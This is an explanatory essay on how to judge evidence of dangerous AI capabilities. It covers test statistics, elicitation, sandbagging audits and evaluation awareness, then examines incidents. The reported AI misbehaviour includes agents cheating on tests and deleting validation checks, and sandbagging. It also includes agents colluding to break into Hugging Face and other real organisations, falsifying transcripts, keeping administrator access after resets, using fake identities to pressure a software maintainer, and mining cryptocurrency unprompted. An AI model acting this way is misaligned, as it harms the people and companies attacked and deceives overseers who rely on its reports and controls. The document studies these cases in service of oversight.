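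Other freelancers are doing well. In a survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet Index*, 45% of digital freelancers reported more work than a year earlier and 15% reported less, though the survey probably missed people who had already given up. More than a third said clients had asked them to fix or finish work that AI had produced. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from that finding, but it is consistent with small jobs disappearing while larger ones survive.

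Even an AI that did a job perfectly might not displace the people who do it. In most places, only a licensed doctor may prescribe drugs, and a company's auditor has to sign the accounts and can lose their licence or face a lawsuit if the accounts are wrong. A client who hires an auditor is partly paying for someone to hold responsible. People in such professions could therefore keep their jobs long after software can do the work, though they would mainly be signing it off. Conversely, an employer could replace people with software that does the job badly but costs much less.

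### Does this sign belong on the list?

Employment figures lag behind what software can do, and they are an even worse measure of whether people are losing control of it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month before the Stanford economists reported no widespread job displacement. If the law required a human signature on every prescription, doctors could all keep their jobs while an AI made every decision.

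The sign is still worth keeping because people can lose control of software by coming to depend on it. Suppose a company dismisses its accountants and gives their work to an AI agent. It can still cancel the agent, but nobody left knows how to close the accounts. If hospitals, banks and power companies did the same, switching off a faulty AI might do more damage than leaving it on. The AI could become hard to remove without copying itself or earning any money. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this, since its sabotage threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily.

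The argument from dependence is convincing, but the number of employed accountants is a poor measure of dependence. Better measures would be how much important work nobody checks and how long people would need to take that work back. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, which is more alarming for someone worried about control than any of the employment figures.

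### A threshold for replacing professionals

The harm here is an organisation that can't function without software that nobody in it is able to check. Employers will be most tempted to create one when an AI can do a whole job as well as the people they employ, so that is the capability to test. As before, the figures are illustrative:

> An AI agent does the whole job of a bookkeeper at 40 small firms for six months. It gets the same access, messages and half-explained requests as a new employee, and no human help with the work. Human bookkeepers do the job at 40 similar firms. Auditors who don't know who did the work find at most as many serious errors in the agent's accounts as in the humans'. At least as many firms want to keep the agent as want to keep their human bookkeeper.

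Each profession needs its own version of the test, and medicine would need far more cases because its rare mistakes can kill. People should start to act when an agent completes half the projects in a test like the Remote Labor Index, working from incomplete briefs and with a client who answers questions. Outside testers would repeat that shorter test every three months. Claude Fable 5.2 already completes close to half the projects, but with complete briefs.

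| Level | Measure | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Licensing exams | Reached in medicine by 2023 |
| Single tasks | GDPval | Reached for well-specified documents and spreadsheets; doubtful when the request leaves out context |
| Whole projects | Remote Labor Index | Not reached; the best agent completes 41.3%, up from 2.5% a year earlier |
| A whole job for six months | The threshold above | Not shown in any profession |
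| Displacement in employment | Payroll records and freelance demand | Fewer openings for beginners, partly for other reasons; no widespread displacement |

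## Checking whether a test result can be trusted

A test of any of these thresholds can produce a false "reached" or a false "not reached". A false "not reached" is usually worse, because people may give a dangerous system too much freedom. A false "reached" leads to expensive safeguards before they are needed and makes people more likely to ignore the next warning. The simplest check on a result is to count the attempts.

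### Sampling error

When Air and colleagues told GPT-5 to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, it failed in all 47 runs. It might still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 47 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)^47

This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 6%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 6%. The 3/*n* rule for rare medical mistakes comes from the same calculation. The uncertainty is much larger with few attempts. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, each model usually got 10 attempts at a task, and 10 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

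A low success rate can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. If each attempt took 30 to 60 minutes on a processor rented at $1 to $2 an hour, all 100 would cost $50 to $200.

The attempts have to be independent, though. A 5% success rate could also mean that a system can always break into one kind of server in twenty and never into the rest. A hundred attempts on the same server would then probably all fail, while attempts on a hundred different servers would almost certainly include a success. Testers should therefore vary the targets as well as repeat the runs.

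Success rates are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy in 29 of 36 runs, or 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. The whole interval is above a threshold of 50%, but testers can't tell from it whether the model has reached a threshold of 80%. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is undecided and the testers need more runs.

Luck can decide the result of the example test for self-maintenance, which requires a system to repair at least 95 of 100 planted faults. A system that repairs 90% of faults in the long run has about a 6% chance of passing. If outsiders test it every three months, it has about a 21% chance of passing at least once in a year. A system whose true rate is exactly 95% would fail about 38% of the time. Planting 400 faults, with the same 95% pass mark, would cut the 90% system's chance of passing a test to less than 0.1%,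 but the 95% system would fail slightly more often, about 44% of the time.

### Elicitation

A model may also fail because the testers gave it poor tools. Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out the model's best performance. It includes choosing the harness, setting the budget, wording the instructions and finding ways around refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models in a basic harness with agents in the best harnesses outsiders had built. In late 2024, when the gap was widest, the better harnesses raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%. The newest model in a basic harness did no better than the previous generation's best agent. A tester using a basic harness could therefore see performance a generation behind what a determined operator could get. The gap has narrowed since, but the institute can't tell whether harnesses matter less now or the benchmark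 has become too easy to show a difference.

Refusals can change the comparison between two models. In Air and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 12, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40. If refusals count as failures, Claude's success rate is about five times GPT-5.4's (73% against 15%). If refusals are excluded, as they should be when comparing capability, it is about two and a half times as high (81% against 33%).

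The wording of a question can affect a test result even when the model cooperates. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Questions chosen to suit one model could leave another guessing almost at random, so the researchers picked the best questions for each model separately, using a fifth of the transcripts for practice. Testers of other capabilities could do the same with practice tasks that don't count towards the score.

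Because no test shows everything a system can do, testers need a margin for what they missed. They can base it on the gains that other people found after earlier tests. Suppose that Dana, the bookkeeping program, repairs 60 of the 100 planted faults in a basic harness. A relative gain of 40% would bring it to 84, above the level of 80 at which people should act. The verdict should then be "not reached, but close enough to act".

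Testers should also check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. If Dana repaired 50 faults with a budget of $10 per fault and 60 with $20, it might well repair more with $40. A failure at $20 would then be weak evidence that Dana would also fail for someone who spent more.

### Cheating

When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

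The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Scoring cheating as failure probably makes the model look weaker than it is, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Scoring it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer without doing the work. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

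Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the testers' problem to a scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 pounds when the same person wears boots. The sensible conclusion is that the scale is broken, not that the person's weight is somewhere in between.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. This judgment is reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence that a particular model follows it.

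A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 11 problems in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts. After Anthropic blocked the leaked answers, the model still solved 8 of the 11. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, so cheating had barely affected this result.

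Testers of self-maintenance should check whether a repair fixed the fault or only stopped it from being reported. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's auditing agents caught models removing validation checks that blocked their progress. If Dana deleted the check that reported a fault, an automatic grader might count the fault as repaired.

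### Sandbagging

A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Its data end in October 2025, but Anthropic has checked later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, another Claude model graded transcripts for signs of deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that the researchers found no explicit sandbagging but warned that they could easily miss subtle cases if the model never mentioned what it was doing. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company had found no sandbagging either.

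Nobody knows how much sandbagging the checks behind these reassuring results would catch. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the first team had trained any of the models.

The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than they would have got on average by tossing a coin for each. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models, partly because the other team had given the models distracting habits such as double negatives. The sandbagger they missed was convincing because it imitated a weaker model's answers,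 including its mistakes.

In the next phase, the investigators could train the models. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It also improved some of the honest models, so the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly.

That failure matters less when judging a threshold, because the tester needs to know what a model can do, not whether it was hiding the ability. The training revealed the full ability in both cases. If an honest model also improves, the first test underestimated it. The example test for self-maintenance could include this training, since the testers planted the faults and know how to repair them.

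But this remedy has limits. The models in the experiment had learned a simple password rule, and Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability may be harder to restore when a model has its own reasons for hiding it. Training on other kinds of task didn't work, so testers need at least one correct example of the task being tested, which they can't get if no person or machine has solved it yet. The study also covered only ten models, including those in a practice round, which is too few to estimate a reliable detection rate.

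### Evaluation awareness

A model that sandbags only during tests must be able to recognise them. Testers measure this ability, called evaluation awareness, mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, asking it to sort transcripts into tests and real use, or examining its internal activity.

OpenAI used written reasoning in a study published on November 3, 2026. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real programming work. Infobae reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

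All six models in this study did worse in the test than in roughly matched real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They often misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Although the matching was approximate, the result shows that testers can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that its true behaviour is worse than its score.

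Li and colleagues asked models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. These scores show what models can recognise when asked, but don't show how often they think about tests unprompted. Their accuracy also depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has verified.

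*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

In the latest figures based on internal activity, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because without the direction, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

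Testers can measure the effect by running the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single unusual task, but Anthropic's audit figures lack this kind of comparison.

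Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested often has little effect on how models behave. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour. Anthropic reported only modest effects for Claude Opus 4.8, which tended to reason about how someone would grade its answers. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

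The hardest case to detect is a closed model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Outsiders usually can't examine its internal activity, and asking the model only works if it answers honestly. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it could have learned to avoid detection.

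### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test can have enough runs, an honest model and good elicitation, and still measure the wrong thing. Simulated services are a common cause. A mock cloud company can make opening an account look too easy by accepting any email address, or too hard by crashing when an agent tries something unusual. OpenAI argues that a test should resemble real use in both the kind of work and its length. It reports that after a long-running model misbehaved inside the company, it turned the incidents into new tests and found that improving the model's scores on them also made the model safer in use. Few test-makers check whether their scores predict anything outside the test.

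Faulty or leaked tasks can shift a score in either direction, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. A human baseline helps catch the faulty ones and shows what a model's score means. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions, experts with doctorates or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that scored 45% in both would beat the experts in biology but not in chemistry. Without the baseline, it would look mediocre in both. The institute's software tasks have a weaker baseline because experts estimated how long each task would take. If they guessed two hours for work that takes one, a model would appear to handle jobs twice as long as it can.

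The developer's interests can also distort a result. A company has a reason to understate a dangerous ability, since a high result may require expensive safeguards, and to overstate a useful one, since customers will pay for it. The ability to do AI research is both useful and dangerous, so it isn't obvious whether a company would understate or overstate its own progress.

Developers don't always assess their own models leniently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in the company's cybersecurity tests. It also states that METR, which did outside testing, agreed with Anthropic's finding of low risk from automated research. Anthropic and METR agreed less about Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that, given METR's estimate of the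 acceleration at Anthropic, the company has no basis for confidence that its models are below the research threshold.

### What independent testers could see in 2026

Independent testing is only as good as the tester's access. Without the weights, for example, an outsider usually can't train a model to check for sandbagging. Outsiders' access varied widely in 2026:

| Tester and subject | Access | Main limit |
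|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a "railfree" version, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the published account |
| METR on Anthropic's research | Confidential data and unreleased models, for 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| METR on Mythos 5.2 | An early version of the underlying model | The early version was better at AI research than the released one |
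| Air and colleagues on closed models | Paid access through the companies' servers | No weights, so the models could not copy themselves |

The UK AI Security Institute and the company Frontier Design also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Access to a model's raw reasoning is valuable because the reasoning often includes statements that the model is cheating or may be in a test. But OpenAI's right of approval makes the result less trustworthy. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation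 as robust oversight. It tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same terms.

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model, so a "not reached" result would probably also hold for the released model, but a "reached" result might not. Readers should check whether the tested version, its harness and its safeguards match the system that people can use.

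### A checklist

If the verdict is "not reached", look for failures that make a capability look smaller:

- The testers made too few attempts to see a rare success.
- They used a basic harness, a small budget or poorly chosen instructions.
- They counted refusals as failures.
- They counted cheating as failure, although the model could have done the task honestly.
- The model sandbagged, or misunderstood what the test was for.
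- Faulty tasks rejected correct work.
- The tester had a reason to report a low score.

If the verdict is "reached", look for failures that make a capability look larger:

- The result came from a lucky run, or from the one test in several that the system passed.
- Somebody helped the system during the test.
- The testers counted cheating as success.
- The model had seen the tasks before or found leaked answers.
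- Simulated services or targets were easier than real ones.
- The tested version was stronger than the one in use.
- The tester had a reason to report a high score.

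## Judging real incidents

Even a test that meets every item on that checklist shows only what a system does when testers give it a task. An incident, a real event in which an AI does harm or exceeds its permissions, can also show the AI's propensity, or what it does without being asked. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, though no tester had told them to. Incidents also happen under real conditions, with weak passwords, alarms that staff dismiss and people who get suspicious.

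Real incidents are poor evidence of how often something happens. The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents behaved well and how many misbehaved unnoticed. Anthropic found three break-ins by its Claude models only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old test records, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

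The first account of an incident tends to come from someone with a stake in it. An AI company wants to look candid and in control, and a security firm sells protection against the attacks it describes.

### Six questions

Six questions bring out most of what an incident can show:

1. Who set the goal? A person may have asked for the harmful act itself, or only for something that the act helped to achieve.
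2. Did the AI have permission for the access it used?
3. Was the system it touched real, and did the AI treat it as real?
4. Did it gain anything lasting, such as money, accounts or computers?
5. Could people stop it, and how long did they take to notice?
6. Who verified the account?

The first three questions are about propensity. An agent that attacks a real company because its instructions call the company a simulation is mistaken about the facts, which is a different worry from an agent that attacks a company it knows is real. The fourth and fifth questions are the most relevant to the warning signs, because a self-sustaining program has to keep what it gains and survive attempts to remove it.

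Headlines use "rogue" for very different events. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, separates four types, whose names are nearly self-explanatory:

- **Breaking in:** an AI gets into a system that belongs to somebody else.
- **Breaking out:** it gets out of the environment that its operators built to contain it.
- **Full escape:** it keeps running somewhere beyond its operators' control.
- **Insider infiltration:** it works inside an organisation and gains control there that nobody granted.

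One incident can belong to several types. Full escape is closest to the program on the popular list. Breaking out falls well short of full escape, because an agent can reach the internet while its weights stay on the machine where it started.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents' tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 discovered they could leave one another notes on a server that supplied them with software. By July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI reports that the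 agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents came up with the attack themselves while pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, which was to pass the test. They expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and get around this check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was a stronger motive than stealing the answers. The scorer made no such check, so the agents attacked a real company partly because of a mistaken belief.

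They had no permission, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined it. They reasoned that the research would be useful to the others, and they were inclined to help their peers.

That 90% is the most alarming figure in the investigation, but it comes from an unusual group. These agents had already found the message board, and many had impossible tasks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and the unreleased model behind most of the attack had been trained to persist and to work with other agents. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents launched. So the incident shows that agents can persuade one another to commit a crime under these conditions, but it is little evidence of how an agent would behave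 when working alone on a routine task such as processing invoices.

Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames the people involved, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent hacking tools and let it run unwatched for days. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the same incident the clearest warning shot so far. Both can be right, because negligence explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face but not why so many of them joined an attack they had recognised as wrong. Careless companies will use AI agents too, so it is worth knowing what agents do under careless supervision.

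### What the agents kept, and how long they kept it

Besides viewing Hugging Face's files, the agents built and maintained shared tools. They also set up a monitoring system that warned the group when OpenAI's machines reset the agents' workspaces. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Some of these gains outlasted the attack. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier activity had left on the software server. They used them to regain administrator access, then took control of a cluster of computers inside OpenAI. This was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, although people often confuse the two. The second group benefited from access it had done nothing to obtain, which shows why defenders need to remove leftover keys as well as stop every agent.

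OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, since it owned the computers. It failed to realise that it needed to:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken over the software server, and took it offline |
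| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its security tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began to contain them |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early entries as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The last entry shows that OpenAI overlooked a running version for six days, even though it had full control of its own machines and had reported the whole model family shut down by July 23. Finding every copy of a program on other people's machines would be much harder.

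The evidence that the attack happened is strong. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained it without knowing who was responsible. The stolen credentials OpenAI later found matched those Hugging Face had identified.

The evidence about motives depends more on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. Agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so the transcripts were not entirely reliable. The investigation did not cover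 the ignored alarms or the events of July 19. The public has only OpenAI's account of those, which is more believable than usual because it is so unflattering to the company.

### Three break-ins by Claude

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April.

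Anthropic had told Claude to break into a fictional target and had stated that the whole environment was a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the lab behind the experiment in which an agent retrained its own model, had left the internet connected. Claude therefore used a connection that was already open, and it had been given no limits on where to look. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

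This is a fair description of how the break-ins began, but the three models involved behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It got into a database and extracted login details.
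- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had noted beforehand that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. When it worked out that the target was real, it stopped.

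Anthropic points out that the newest model behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three cases. The warning deserves more weight than the pattern because each model faced a different scenario, and the research model might have come across clearer evidence.

The most relevant detail for the warning signs is that Mythos 5 couldn't raise the money for a phone number. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get the money and failed at all of them, though it was skilled enough to plant malicious code on strangers' machines. It then found a free email provider that didn't require a phone number, which shows the limits of relying on lack of money to contain an agent.

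People stopped these runs late or not at all. The package registry's automatic defences removed the malicious package, but nobody connected the break-ins to Claude until Anthropic searched its records in late July. The company halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic and Irregular investigated themselves, and at the time of the announcement they were still discussing an outside review with METR.

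### Fake identities and a suspicious maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month. It gave seven models security challenges in 122 runs and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

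In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

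The agent performed poorly against the threshold for passing as a human. It kept up its identities for three days at most and failed to convince the person it most needed to convince. The incident is more important as evidence of propensity, because nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI had never before seen a model use social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) on real people.

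But it is uncertain how real those people seemed to the agent, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. In some runs, a faulty prompt also suggested that the challenge had no legitimate solution. This can't fully explain why agents overstepped, since they also did so in other runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

The counts imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% can't be treated as a rate for the model because the runs were not independent. As at OpenAI, one agent's gains passed to later agents. It left public messages offering to cooperate, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single bad run could therefore have produced several others.

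The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the network on July 28, three days after the activity began, and ended every run within an hour. Nobody was watching the test itself, so detection depended on a volunteer's judgment and a general network alarm. The institute published its own account, planned a review by METR and declined interviews with Scientific American. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service, so a second source supports at least part of the institute's account.

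Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that, on the same day as the institute's announcement, OpenAI disclosed another case of its models hacking companies.

### Mining cryptocurrency, with and without orders

Two incidents involve a more direct way to get money. Cryptocurrency mining uses computing power to earn coins, so an AI that mines on somebody else's processors is in effect stealing an income.

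The first incident comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on the training of an agent called ROME by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected an intruder, but after comparing the alarms with the model's records, it found that the agent had started the activity. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do either, according to a passage of the paper quoted in PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026).

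The account comes from the team that trained the agent. If it is right, the mining is the clearest case of propensity here, because the training tasks didn't call for money. The team attributes the mining to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A model exploring this way may stumble on mining without any plan to support itself. The mining would count as a step towards resource autonomy only if the agent had controlled the coins and spent them on staying in operation. A firewall was enough to expose the activity.

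In the second incident, the agent was following people's orders. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent, known as "Skynet", that criminals had built to carry out up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. These included stealing passwords, installing mining software and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks like an unprotected AI service.

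The agent would also have run on other people's AI services, leaving the victims to pay for its model use. Luna, the San Francisco shopkeeper, failed because its model use cost about as much as the shop took in. An agent that steals its model access avoids that expense and can survive on almost no income. No single provider can cut it off as long as it keeps finding new victims.

However, Symantec saw how the agent was designed but not how well it performed. The decoy never ran the agent's tools, so the 100,000 is a limit in the instructions rather than a count of attacks. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but they came from tens of thousands of addresses and don't show how well this agent works. The agent was built to serve its operators, who wanted money, although its name encourages people to imagine a machine with its own ambitions. The incident is evidence of what criminals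 are trying to build.

### The outages of November 2026

The same questions apply to a false alarm. In a Fox News interview on November 16, 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated his unnamed contact's theory about self-fixing software. He called the software "SI", for superintelligence, the term President Trump prefers. In the same interview, he described the failures as unrelated and ruled out a cyberattack with "98% certainty", according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026).

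Investigators found more ordinary causes. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect that had entered its network servers in July and stayed hidden until traffic surged while 14% of the servers were down for another reason. In air traffic control, old equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. At one of the two sites involved, in Arkansas, a contractor had been installing a new router. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) quotes the head of the Federal Aviation Administration as saying there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Both findings were preliminary, and the aviation investigators had not yet identified the faulty equipment.

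The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that companies and officials blamed faulty updates, wrong settings and technical errors, but several experts were not satisfied with these explanations. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent behind the failures was very unlikely but would not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared cause, such as a supplier, an update or AI.

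Marlin's argument can be checked roughly. If large failures occur independently, at an average of *λ* a week, the chance of six or more in one week is

1 − *e*^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2 + *λ*³/6 + *λ*⁴/24 + *λ*⁵/120)

If failures average one a week, a week with six or more would come about once in 32 years. If something tripled the average, such a week would come about every 12 weeks. So Marlin may well be right about a shared cause, but the cause need not be an AI acting on its own. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, suggested a more mundane one, that many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner likewise pointed to the rush to patch holes that AI had found, which would mean AI contributed to the outages by causing people to hurry.

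Investigators can test Mullin's theory by checking the failed systems' records. If a program had rewritten those systems, the records should contain changes that no engineer wrote or approved. Mullin pointed to no such change. For now, no evidence connects the outages to self-maintaining software, but the root cause of the aviation failure is still undetermined.

False alarms also cause harm. Conspiracy theories about the outages led people in the United States and Britain to panic-buy generators, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). That article reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights, while IBTimes UK reports 12,462 for November 13 alone. The figures may cover different periods. The article summarizes reporting by The Guardian, so it and The Guardian's reporting count as a single confirmation.

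### Which signs the incidents bear on

Judged by these six questions, the incidents provide much more evidence about obtaining resources than about the other three signs. In each case the AI took or tried to take what it needed, or its operators meant it to, so none of the incidents counts towards the threshold for resource autonomy, which requires the AI to earn money. But stolen computing runs a program as well as rented computing until the owner notices. None of the incidents was a full escape, and none involved an employer replacing a professional.

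| Incident | Type | Sign it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack and its sequel at OpenAI | Breaking out and breaking in; the sequel resembles insider infiltration | Resources: took computers and accounts, some of which later agents reused. Self-maintenance: slight evidence, from shared tools that the agents kept working |
| Claude's three break-ins | Breaking in | Resources: looked for money and failed to get it |
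| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Attempted breaking in | Passing as a human: tried it unprompted, and a maintainer refused |
| Alibaba-linked agent | Breaking out, with some features of insider infiltration | Resources: diverted processors to mining without a request |
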